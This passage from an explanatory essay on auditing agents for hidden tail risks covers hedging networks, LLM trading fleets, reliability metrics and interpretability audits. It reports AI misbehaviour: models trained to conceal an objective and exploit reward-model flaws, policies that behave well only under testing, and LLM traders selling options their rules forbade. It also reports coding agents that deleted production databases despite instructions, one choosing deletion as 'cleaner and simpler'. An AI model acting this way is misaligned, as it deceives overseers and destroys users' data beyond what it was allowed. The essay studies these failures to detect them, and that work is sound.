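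Wu and Hilton give a theoretical reason to pursue activation methods even where searching works better. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse, no search will find an input that produces a given code. But anyone who knows that the codes behave like random numbers can calculate how often that code will appear. A search could fail in the same way on a model that misbehaves only in response to a secret trigger. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for this with a distribution of inputs so broad that it gives some probability, however small, to any input the model might receive in use. A method that could estimate the chance of a catastrophe under that distribution might expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Developers could also train the model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this means training on the failures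 found, which is already common practice, but an activation method could lower the risk of failures that nobody has found.

Current methods are far from this. Wu and Hilton's experiments covered single tokens from models with at most four layers, and a real trigger might produce activations unlike any in the sample. Later work has advanced in two directions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* still uses importance sampling but trains an altered copy of the model to produce the event, so it needs no initial examples. For particular tokens that appear with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. It still needs a signal showing which changes to the model make the event more likely.

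The other direction avoids sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, estimates a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The method is much more efficient than sampling and could eventually reduce the compute needed to train against losses that come mainly from rare events. So far it applies to simple, untrained networks with random weights.

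## Inspection: reading the strategy instead of its results

An inspector can work out what an insurance company would owe after an earthquake from its contracts alone, even if none has ever happened. An agent's exposure to a condition is how much its result would change if that condition changed. Similarly, an inspector can often work this out from the agent's behaviour and some knowledge of the world, before the condition has ever occurred.

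The speeding car needs about 56 metres to brake to a stop from 100 km/h on a dry road and about 390 metres on ice. An inspector who knows its speed can conclude that, at that speed, it would hit an obstacle 100 metres ahead on an icy road, even if every recorded trip was on dry roads. To find out whether the car would slow down on ice, the inspector can feed sensor readings from an icy road to its policy and check the speed it sets.

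Inspection works without near misses, which a statistical forecast needs. But the inspector has to know which conditions matter and what the agent's actions would lead to.

### Exposure regressions

The least intrusive method uses only the agent's results and a record of the conditions. A regression fits a line through the two, and the slope measures the exposure. A single slope can mislead, because it averages over good and bad conditions. Lo therefore fits two:

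$$R_t = a + b^+ M_t^+ + b^- M_t^- + e_t.$$

R_t is a fund's return in month t. M_t⁺ is the return of the S&P 500 if it rose that month and zero otherwise, and M_t⁻ is the index's return if it fell and zero otherwise. The intercept a is the fund's expected return when the market does not move, and e_t is the part of the fund's return that the equation does not explain.

Lo fitted this equation to indices of hedge funds over the 47 months from January 1996 to November 1999. These are three of the results:

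| Type of fund | Monthly return in a flat market | Sensitivity, rising market | Sensitivity, falling market | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging-market shares | 3.78% | 0.16 | 1.49 | 11% |
| Merger arbitrage (bets that announced takeovers will go through) | 1.35% | 0.04 | 0.27 | 27% |
| Option arbitrage | 4.48% | −0.78 | 0.33 | 7% |

When the S&P 500 rose by 10%, the emerging-market funds gained about 1.6% more than in a flat month. When it fell by 10%, they lost about 14.9% relative to a flat month. Their overall correlation with the S&P 500 was only 0.29, so an investor relying on that number would have expected much more protection from a crash than the funds offered.

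The estimates are rough. Each emerging-market slope has a standard error of about 0.5, so the gap between 0.16 and 1.49 is less than twice its own standard error. The gap for merger arbitrage is smaller but better established. The option-arbitrage funds seem to have done best when the market barely moved and worse after a move in either direction, as a seller of options would, but their slope in falling markets is not clearly different from zero.

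Splitting the record by market conditions would also have exposed Capital Decimation Partners, the simulated fund that sold insurance against crashes, but rather late. Lo's monthly figures include five months in which the S&P 500 fell by more than 5%. The fund lost money in all five, by 9.7% on average, and in only one of the other 91 months. But four of those five months came after July 1998. An investor who checked at the end of that July would have had 79 months of data with one such fall, and the fund lost 0.1% that month.

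Correlations between agents can hide a shared exposure in the same way. Lo considers two funds whose returns are unrelated except for a rare shock that hits both. If the shock has probability p and variance σ_z², and each fund's own fluctuations have variance σ_ε², the correlation between them is

$$\frac{p}{p + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_z^2}.$$

If the shock has probability p = 0.001 and a variance ten times that of the ordinary fluctuations, the overall correlation is about 1%, but during the shock it is 91%. Similarly, the delays of identical cars in a fleet could look unrelated until an icy morning delays them all together.

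Agent B's ordinary returns never vary, so a regression would need a risk score instead. For the car, the inspector could use the distance left after braking, which shrinks on wet roads and gives some warning of what would happen on ice.

### Comparison with a reference policy

If a simple, well-understood policy exists for the same task, an inspector can subtract its actions from the agent's and study the difference. François, Gauthier and colleagues did this in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?* (2024) with a neural network trained to protect the seller of an option. They wanted to know whether the network had also learned to gamble, as Horikawa and Nakagawa had argued it would in certain idealised markets.

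In one simulation, a share index starts at 100. The seller has sold a call option for 3.16 and after 63 trading days must pay the buyer any amount by which the index exceeds 100. The seller can offset this risk by trading shares every day. The reference policy is delta hedging, the standard method, in which the seller holds a number of shares equal to the rate at which the option's value changes with the index.

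The network instead chooses its holdings to minimise the CVaR of the hedging error, which is the payout minus the value of the seller's portfolio. François and colleagues trained it on 400,000 simulated price paths and tested it on 100,000 new ones. They used a simulator with time-varying volatility, fitted to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020, and limited how much the network could borrow.

François and colleagues then subtracted the delta-hedging position from the network's position each day. The option's payout cancels out, leaving a trading strategy that requires no starting capital. If the network is only hedging, there is no reason to expect this remainder to make a profit. They call it a statistical arbitrage if the CVaR of its loss is negative, meaning that it makes money on average even over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

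They specify CVaR by confidence level, so their 95% is α = 0.05 here:

| Tail level α in training | Improvement in CVaR over delta hedging | Mean profit of the remainder | CVaR of the remainder's loss | Rank correlation with delta hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.37 | −1.31 | −0.27 |
| 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.37 | −1.17 | −0.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.37 | −1.04 | −0.27 |
| 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.37 | −0.81 | −0.27 |
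| 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.37 | 0.07 | −0.27 |
| 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.04 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.23 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.37 | 2.12 | 0.97 |

The networks trained on the worst 80% of outcomes or more (α ≥ 0.8) added a bet to the hedge that met the formal definition of speculation. At α = 0.5 the bet narrowly missed the definition, but it made the same average profit, and François and colleagues treat it as effectively speculative. At α = 0.15 and below, the networks closely followed delta hedging, and the rest of their holdings lost a little money on average while reducing the risk of the whole position. François and colleagues tested no values between 0.15 and 0.5, so where speculation begins is unknown.

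The networks that gambled scored best on their own objective. At α = 0.8, the improvement over delta hedging was about ten times as large as at α = 0.1. An evaluator who saw only these scores could have concluded that the network hedged extremely well, even though its holdings had almost nothing to do with the option. The remainder earned 43% of the option's price on average, but François and colleagues describe its tail of losses as very fat.

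The speculative bet was probably simple. The simulated index rises by about 15% a year on average, and the profit was nearly identical for all five values of α from 0.5 upwards. This would happen if each network borrowed as much as it could and bought shares.

The result also qualifies the case for CVaR as a training objective. CVaR at α = 0.5 still rewards gains in a large part of the distribution, and these can offset the losses from a bet. François and colleagues mention objectives that ignore gains altogether as an alternative, with some loss of profit. They tested only one option in one simulated market, so other tasks may need a different α.

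Subtraction works in finance because the profits of two positions add up. Driving outcomes can't be subtracted this way, since a faster car soon reaches different places and meets different traffic. An inspector can instead put both policies in the same situation, find where their actions differ, and simulate what follows from each. The reference policy also has to behave well in the conditions of interest, because if it too drives too fast on ice, the comparison won't reveal that fault.

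### Where the profit comes from

An inspector can also break an agent's profit down by source and read the log of its decisions. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) did both for eight language models that traded options in a replay of the 2025 American market. The models traded around earnings announcements, traded options that expired the same day, and added options to a portfolio of shares. The system saved their stated reasons, orders, trades and holdings.

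The models mostly bought options, whereas Capital Decimation Partners sold them. In 645 of 755 earnings cases (85%), the models paid for their position up front. They most often chose spreads, which limit both the gain and the loss by combining a bought option with a cheaper sold one. In 76 cases, the models received money up front, as an insurer does. Luo and colleagues classify 32 of those as options sold without protection, although the task's rules prohibited them.

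Sold options were somewhat more common in same-day trading. Pooling the eight models gives the following results:

| First trade in the contract | Contracts traded | Share that made money | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a call | 2,054 | 32% | −$21,400 |
| Bought a put | 2,359 | 37% | $5,500 |
| Sold a call | 394 | 56% | −$3,900 |
| Sold a put | 497 | 63% | $3,600 |

Some of the sold options were part of spreads, so the table overstates how often the models took an unprotected risk. Even so, selling the options resembled selling insurance, with frequent gains and larger losses. One model, MiniMax-M3, made money on 59% of the calls it sold but lost $1,700 on them overall, because its average loss was about five times its average gain.

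The overall results show the opposite pattern from a hidden tail-risk strategy. Every model lost money in the typical earnings case and the typical same-day session. Across both tasks, Luo and colleagues counted 38 exceptionally large gains and five exceptionally large losses. The agents traded poorly, but there is little sign that they hid a crash risk behind steady profits.

The breakdown of profit by source supports this conclusion. If V is the value of an option, S the share price, σ the volatility that option prices imply, and t time, then over a short interval

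$$\Delta V \approx \delta\,\Delta S + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\,(\Delta S)^2 + \theta\,\Delta t + \nu\,\Delta\sigma + \varepsilon.$$

The first term is the profit from the direction of the share price. The second comes from the size of its moves in either direction, the third from the passage of time, and the fourth from changes in expected volatility. The last term, ε, is the profit left over after the other terms. A further term for interest rates is negligible here.

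In same-day trading, every model lost between $98 and $271 per session from the passage of time and gained between $76 and $211 from large price moves. Someone who sells insurance has the reverse pattern, earning steadily as time passes and losing money on large moves. The signs of these two terms would therefore have revealed that Capital Decimation Partners was selling insurance during its calm early years, long before its losses in 1998.

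The breakdown is less reliable around sudden jumps, which is when a tail-risk strategy would take its large losses. One model's earnings trades lost an average of $614, but the formula attributes an average gain of $32,689 to large price moves and an average loss of $31,340 to the unexplained term. Luo and colleagues point out that the formula assumes small moves and that most recorded option prices around earnings were out of date. In same-day trading, a more exact calculation accounted for 80% to 93% of the price changes.

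### What the decision logs revealed

Comparing the models' holdings with their instructions produced some of the most useful findings. In one task, the models had to hold a fixed number of shares and buy put options to protect them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had the third-best reduction in maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a previous peak). But for four of the five assets, it held fewer shares than required on 58 to 246 of the year's 250 trading days, and at some point it held none. Some of its apparent hedging skill may have come from not owning the shares.

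A fixed rule for buying puts provided another useful comparison. Both the rule and the models trailed an unprotected portfolio by about eight percentage points on average, but the rule reduced the maximum drawdown by 8.2 points and the models by only 4.2. The models therefore gave up about as much return for about half the protection.

The logs also contained mistakes that could create a tail risk. If a model owns an option and sends the sell order twice, it may end up having sold an option it doesn't own. Luo and colleagues replayed the recorded decisions with a safeguard against duplicate closing orders. The safeguard changed the holdings in 93 of 816 same-day sessions, including 43 of 102 for Qwen3-235B-A22B. That model's worst session improved from a loss of 7.4% to a loss of 4.6%, while the other models' worst sessions did not change.

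Rejected orders are also informative, because they record risks that the agent tried to take but that don't appear in its profits. In same-day trading, the system's risk checks rejected between 7.0% and 66.1% of orders, depending on the model.

There is less evidence on how leverage (the size of an agent's positions relative to its capital) built up over time. Luo and colleagues describe "leverage stacking", in which an agent keeps extending or adding to its positions until it carries far more risk than it started with. They blame it for losses of more than 100% in earnings trades, but the worst earnings loss in their results is 30.5%.

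An experiment with three of the models offers indirect evidence. When Luo and colleagues hid the models' holdings from them, the average maximum drawdown in same-day trading rose from 4.4% to 12.4%, even though the models traded about half as often. This may well be because agents that can't see what they own build up larger positions, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. The average return rose by 2.4 percentage points, although the typical change was a loss for all three models. The differences in return were not statistically significant, but an evaluator who went by the average would have preferred the models that couldn't see their holdings.

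### Policies that people can read or check

A neural network's weights are unreadable, but its behaviour is sometimes simple enough to copy into a readable form. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained decision trees to imitate neural-network policies. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, that ends in an action. The training gives most weight to situations where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

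On a simplified version of the video game Pong, the tree performed as well as the network. It was also small enough for an automated solver to check every starting position. The solver found a position from which an early version of the tree would lose, and Bastani and colleagues eventually obtained a tree that provably never loses.

This approach scales poorly. The trees worked because the inputs were a few meaningful numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. A tree that takes camera images as input would have to branch on individual pixels, and a tree large enough to copy a complex policy could be as hard to read as the network. The tree may also differ from the network in rare situations, so a proof about the tree offers protection only if the tree is deployed in place of the network.

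Developers can avoid the copying step if the policy is readable from the start. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* provides a recent example, in which language models wrote rules for admitting work to graphics processors. An engineer can check such a rule for missing cases before using it.

Reachability analysis checks a network without translating it. Starting from a set of possible states, a program calculates bounds on the actions the network could choose, then on the states those actions could lead to, and repeats this for each step. If none of these sets includes a crash, the policy is safe from every starting state. Suppose the car's speed can be anything up to 100 km/h and its tyres' grip anything from dry road to ice. Its stopping distance can then be anything up to 390 metres, so a proof that it can always stop within 100 metres will fail, even if no one has seen it crash.

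In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) applied this to networks modelled on ACAS X, the system that warns pilots of collisions. They proved that the networks would prevent collisions as long as the aircraft manoeuvred within certain limits. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

Such a proof covers rare events as fully as common ones, which no number of test episodes can do. But it holds only for the mathematical description of the world that it assumes. These networks also had just a handful of inputs, and for larger networks the bounds tend to become so loose that the analysis can't rule out a crash even when the policy is safe. Nobody can yet write down the set of all harmful outcomes for a language model that uses a computer, let alone prove that the model won't reach one.

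### Searching a language model for undisclosed aims

Inspectors can look for signs of an undisclosed aim in a language model's internal activations. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including exploiting known flaws in their scoring, and to hide this aim. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model.

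Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found the model's hidden aim. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data contained documents about the scoring flaws that a search could find. An aim that emerged by itself during training might leave no such documents.

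Later work has automated and enlarged these tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. An AI investigator examined them with various tools. Tools for reading internal activations sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompt the model and study its answers. Some tools that worked well in isolation did not help the investigator. For now, access to a model's internals works better as a supplement to behavioural tests than as a replacement for them.

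These audits also look for a secret aim, which a tail-risk strategy may not have. An inspector would find no intention to crash in the speeding car's network, and would learn more by checking whether the network represents ice. If it does and the car still doesn't slow down, the likely cause is the reward or the objective. If the network has no representation of ice, the car was probably never trained on it.

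### When disclosed actions are unreadable

Someone might object that inspection assumes too much, since an agent can disclose everything it does and still leave people none the wiser. Lo's second fund, which disclosed every shareholding and still hid a bet against a crash, is a good example. Names can mislead too. Some of the language models' portfolios held shares and sold call options on them, a cautious-sounding strategy known as a covered call. If the share price ends at S and the option's strike price is K, the position is worth

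$$S - \max(S-K,0) = K - \max(K-S,0).$$

The right-hand side is the value of K dollars in cash plus a sold put option. A covered call therefore carries the same risk as selling insurance against a fall in the share price.

Another problem is the amount of text. The eight models in Luo and colleagues' study generated about 129 million tokens, or very roughly 100 million words, which is more than anyone could read. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its decision.

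The objection is valid for raw disclosure. Lo proposes giving investors a small number of risk measures instead, such as how much the fund would lose if the market fell. These can be calculated from the positions without interpreting each trade. For an agent, the equivalent is to run the policy on chosen inputs and record how its actions change.

The same approach works for an agent's stated reasons. Luo and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and reran the same cases. When they removed the sensitivities of option prices and the price history at several time scales, the average number of trades per same-day session fell from 29.5 to 4.4, and one model stopped trading in 96% of sessions. Removing the news barely changed how often the models traded around earnings. An inspector can test whether an agent takes account of a danger by removing or altering the information about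 it and checking whether the agent acts differently.

This doesn't help with a danger that nobody thinks to ask about. It also fails if the policy can distinguish the inspector's artificial inputs from real ones.

### An audit of Agent B

Suppose Agent A is a delivery car that earns 1.0 per trip. Agent B is a faster car that earns 1.2 per trip but loses 1,000 if it crashes on black ice. An auditor has B's policy and a record of 1,000 trips without a crash.

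| Method | Question the auditor asks | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure regression | Does B's stopping margin shrink as the road gets more slippery? | Yes, it is already much smaller on wet roads |
| Reference policy | Where do B and A act differently? | B is faster on every trip, including in freezing weather |
| Profit by source | What does B do to earn the extra 0.2? | It drives too fast to stop in time on ice |
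| Decision log | Does a low temperature reading ever change B's speed? | No |
| Decision tree | At what temperature or level of grip does B slow down? | The tree contains no such rule |
| Reachability analysis | Can B always stop within the distance it can see? | Not if the possible conditions include ice |
| Network internals | Does B's network represent ice? | If not, B probably never met ice in training |

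The auditor now knows how B could crash, but not how often it would. B is the better choice on average only if it crashes less than about once in 5,000 trips, and 1,000 trips without a crash are too few to show whether it does. Knowing the cause makes the crash rate easier to estimate, because ice is far more common than crashes on ice, and weather stations already record the conditions that produce ice.

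Suppose the weather records indicate that one trip in 2,000 encounters black ice, and B crashes in a fifth of simulated icy trips. Its crash rate is then about 1 in 10,000. The crashes reduce B's mean return by about 0.1 per trip, half of what B gains by driving fast, which leaves the mean at about 1.10. The auditor has arrived at B's true mean without observing a real crash, but the estimate depends on the accuracy of the weather records and the simulator. If black ice is twice as common as the recorded rate, B's advantage over A disappears.

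## Repeated trials and deployment records of language-model agents

Giving an agent the same task several times shows how much its results vary by chance. Most benchmarks for language-model agents run each task once and report the share that the agent completes. A single run of each task can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks from one that fails each task one time in ten.

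Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times and scored 14 models on twelve metrics in four groups:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in every run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the instructions are reworded |
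| Predictability | Calibration (stated confidence matches the success rate); discrimination (confidence is higher for successes than for failures); Brier score (the squared error of stated confidence) |
| Safety | Compliance (share of tasks without a rule violation); harm severity (how serious the violations are) |

Rabanser and colleagues used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. These tasks involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. They also used airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In these tasks, the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

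### How the metrics count a rare failure

Let p̂_t be the share of successful runs on task t, and σ̂_t² the sample variance of the outcomes, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Over T tasks, outcome consistency is

$$C_{\mathrm{out}} = 1-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\hat\sigma_t^2}{\epsilon+\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)},$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by p̂_t(1 − p̂_t) is meant to separate consistency from ability, so that a weak agent can score as well as a strong one.

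With five runs, the sample variance is 1.25 times p̂_t(1 − p̂_t) whenever the results are mixed, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. If all five runs have the same result, the variance is zero. The metric therefore effectively counts the tasks with identical results, including those the agent failed every time. An agent that fails at random in one run out of 10,000 would score almost 1, however much damage the failure did.

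The safety metrics do take damage into account. A language model reads the record of each task and looks for violations, such as skipping an identity check. A violation has a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high, and only the worst violation in a task counts. The combined score is

$$R_{\mathrm{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}].$$

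An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks. Because the scale stops at 1, deleting a company's entire database counts for no more than four minor violations.

Rabanser and colleagues call safety violations "inherently a tail phenomenon" and argue that an agent shouldn't get a high safety score just because its catastrophes are rare. They therefore treat safety as a separate requirement and average only the other three dimensions into the headline reliability score. This prevents good consistency from offsetting severe harm, but it also means the headline score doesn't measure severe harm.

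### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The models date from early 2024 to late 2025. Over 18 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while the headline reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which matters if, for example, an agent sometimes charges a customer before checking that the item is in stock.

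Newer models were generally better calibrated, but on GAIA most became worse at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, so low confidence was a less useful warning of failure.

The safety results were more encouraging. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. But five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 episodes. Even if none contained a severe violation, the 95% upper bound on the probability of one would be 2.3% per episode, and five runs of one task are less informative than single runs of five different tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also note that they reduced random variation in the models' output where they could, so agents may be less reliable under ordinary settings.

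They argue that such tests could have given warning of known incidents, including one in July 2025 in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database (the live one that customers use) despite instructions not to change it. But they matched the incidents to the metrics afterwards and did not test the agents involved. A severity score would have revealed the danger only if a test run had included a similar deletion.

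### Reliability on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studied how success depends on the length of a task. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks, sorted by how long a person would need, and ran each task three times with two versions of the agent software. This produced 23,392 episodes. These are the averages for the standard version, with partial credit for completed parts of a task:

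| Time a person would need | Tasks completed | Partial credit, programming | Partial credit, web research | Partial credit, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Performance fell most on programming tasks and barely changed on document processing. This is partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of its difficulty for an agent. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

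Results on short tasks could also mislead someone choosing a model. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but came fourth on the longest, at 66.7%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost equal on the shortest tasks and 20 percentage points apart on the longest.

Some decline is unavoidable if every step carries a risk. If an agent fails at each step with probability ε, independently of the other steps, it completes T steps with probability

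$$(1-\epsilon)^T.$$

An agent with a 1% chance of failing at each step completes 92% of eight-step tasks but only 72% of 32-step tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of nine models, found that success fell as tasks got longer, except on tasks that were trivial for the model. According to the paper, a model that does well at eight steps can fail almost completely at 32.

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than this formula predicts, but eight of the ten models in their study did better than it predicts. One of their examples, Qwen3 30B, did worse. It completed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, for tasks with four times as many steps, but the model completed only 22.2% of them. The study is good evidence that reliability falls as tasks get longer, but not that it generally falls faster than independent errors would cause.

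Failures also cluster on particular tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier τ-bench result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, GPT-4o would have completed only about 2% of them eight times in a row. It must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, and a tester could look for what the unreliable ones had in common.

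The same arithmetic applies to catastrophes. A loss with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step would occur in less than 0.1% of 8-step episodes but almost 10% of 1,000-step episodes. An estimate of the risk per episode based on short tasks would therefore be far too low for long ones.

Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. The best performers on long tasks seemed to have the most, with DeepSeek V3 at 19% of the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 at 13%. This is weak evidence that strong agents follow a tail-risk strategy, taking ambitious risks that sometimes go badly wrong, because the detector measures how varied an agent's tool use is over five consecutive calls. Its threshold requires at least four different tools, so it might flag a capable agent that searched, read, edited and tested a file, and it would miss an agent stuck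 repeating one call.

Neither success nor partial credit measures the size of a loss. An agent that gives up immediately and an agent that erases the user's other projects would both score zero.

### Forced liquidations in a trading fleet

Trading records measure every failure in money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of language-model agents that traded cryptocurrency over about six months. In the first, 3,505 user-funded accounts traded real money for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second began in June and had between 91 and 117 agents active at a time. Most of its accounts started with $10,000 in imaginary money and traded at live prices.

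The second fleet traded with leverage. At 5x leverage, a price drop of about 20% uses up the money set aside to cover a position's losses. The exchange then forcibly closes the position, which is called liquidation.

Between 8 June and 24 July, the second fleet closed 6,400 positions. Of these, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, and those 205 accounted for 74% of the gross loss, the total lost on all losing positions. Liquidations were concentrated in one configuration. Users set their agents' trading style in written instructions and adjusted habits such as trading frequency with sliders from 1 to 5. Agents that followed price trends and had the frequency slider at 5 held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations (62%).

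By these numbers, about 18% of positions in that configuration ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of all others. The fleet-wide rate of 3.2% describes neither group well. Seventy different agents used the configuration, so the concentration did not come from one reckless agent. None of the 411 trend-following positions at lower frequency settings ended in liquidation, so trend-following alone was not enough to cause it. When positions were compared within the same day, the odds of liquidation were still about 22 times as high in the risky configuration, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 37.

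A table of liquidations by setting was enough to find this pattern, which an operator who recorded only the fleet average would have missed. Building such a table requires a log of every position, including the uneventful ones, and the settings in use at the time.

### Leverage that ignored volatility

A cautious trader would normally use less leverage when prices are moving a lot. Barton and colleagues divided the positions into six equal groups by how much the price had varied over the previous 24 hours:

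| Market at entry | Hourly standard deviation of price changes | Median leverage | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest sixth | 0.31% | 5 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Most volatile sixth | 1.75% | 5 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

The correlation between volatility and leverage was practically zero. The agents even tended to take slightly larger positions in more volatile markets.

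If hourly price changes are independent, a one-day fall of 20% is about 13 standard deviations in the calmest group of markets and 2.3 in the most volatile. The same leverage therefore carried very different risks. A 20% fall should almost never happen in the calmest markets, so some of the liquidated positions probably had much higher leverage than the median.

This resembles the car that keeps its speed on ice, but users also influenced the agents' leverage. Leverage rose by about 0.4 for each level of the risk slider, and when users named a figure in their instructions, the agents mostly followed it. Differences between individual agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. Better judgement by the language model might not have changed the leverage where the user had effectively fixed it in advance.

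Barton and colleagues also tried to make agents calculate and state how far the price would have to move to cause liquidation before they opened a position. The agents did so 45% of the time. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others.

Stating the distance probably didn't cause the liquidations. An agent about to take a large risk has more reason to mention the distance, and nobody randomly assigned agents to state it. But agents that stated it chose positions of the same size as those that didn't. An agent can therefore describe a danger and still act as if it didn't matter.

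### A probe for liquidation risk

Barton and colleagues next tested whether a neural network's internal activations could reveal which positions would end in liquidation. The model that made most of the trades ran on another company's servers, so they could not read its activations. Instead, they gave the same text to a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on its activations. The text described the market and the account, and ended with the agent's order.

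For comparison, another classifier used 25 ordinary measurements. Both ranked the positions by risk, and Barton and colleagues checked the riskiest 10%:

| Method | Liquidations caught, out of 205 | Flagged positions that ended in liquidation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | about 20 | 3.2% |
| 25 ordinary measurements | 57 | 8.9% |
| Probe | 71 | 11.1% |

The probe detected 14 more liquidations than the ordinary measurements but missed 134. Its precision, averaged over all possible cut-offs, was higher by 0.015, with a 90% interval for the difference from 0.001 to 0.031. Barton and colleagues call the result provisional.

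The small model's activations improved on the ordinary measurements only after the model had processed the order. The probe might therefore help to screen orders just before they reach the exchange, but it gave no earlier warning. The result also doesn't show that the trading agent represented the risk, since the activations came from a different model.

### Bad on average too

The second fleet's losses were concentrated in a few positions, but any sensible summary of its agents' returns, including the average, would have looked bad, as it would for the option traders in *LiveOption*. The fleet had lost about $217,000 by 26 July, mostly in imaginary money, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. In one week in August, 15% of its active agents made a profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. Even excluding liquidations, the median position lost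 money in the calmest markets and lost more in the most volatile ones.

The record still shows how tail risk can concentrate in one configuration and how a safeguard can fail. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, with about 60% of the improvement coming from avoided liquidations. None of the exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable. In one 48-hour period, an error in the trading software left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. An inspector who read only the agents' trading plans would have assumed these orders were in place.

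Trading was also easier in the simulation than on the real exchange. Orders always went through at the current price, and liquidations happened only after prices had moved about twice as far as the real exchange would have allowed. The people who built the fleets ran the study themselves, which gave them unusually complete logs but also an interest in the results. They do report that the fleet lost money, and they retracted three earlier findings.

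Positions in such a fleet are strongly correlated. On 22 July, 86 of the 91 active agents used the same language model. In the first fleet, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Barton and colleagues found that error margins calculated as if positions were independent are about 2.5 times too narrow. The 6,400 positions came from only 47 days, so the record contains much less information about a market crash than its size suggests.

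### Coding agents that deleted data

Reports of coding agents destroying data are closer to examples of hidden tail risk, since many of the users had found the agents helpful enough to trust them with important systems. However, these reports describe individual disasters and rarely include sessions in which nothing went wrong. Three cases from 2026 show what can be learned from such reports.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, described the first in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata, 2026). On 26 February, Grigorev was using the coding agent Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a list called a state file. The file was on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates.

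Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates and then transferred the old files. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live course platform. It then decided that deleting everything through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing items individually. The command erased the platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work and that database's visible backups. The hosting company, Amazon Web Services, found a hidden copy and restored it a day later.

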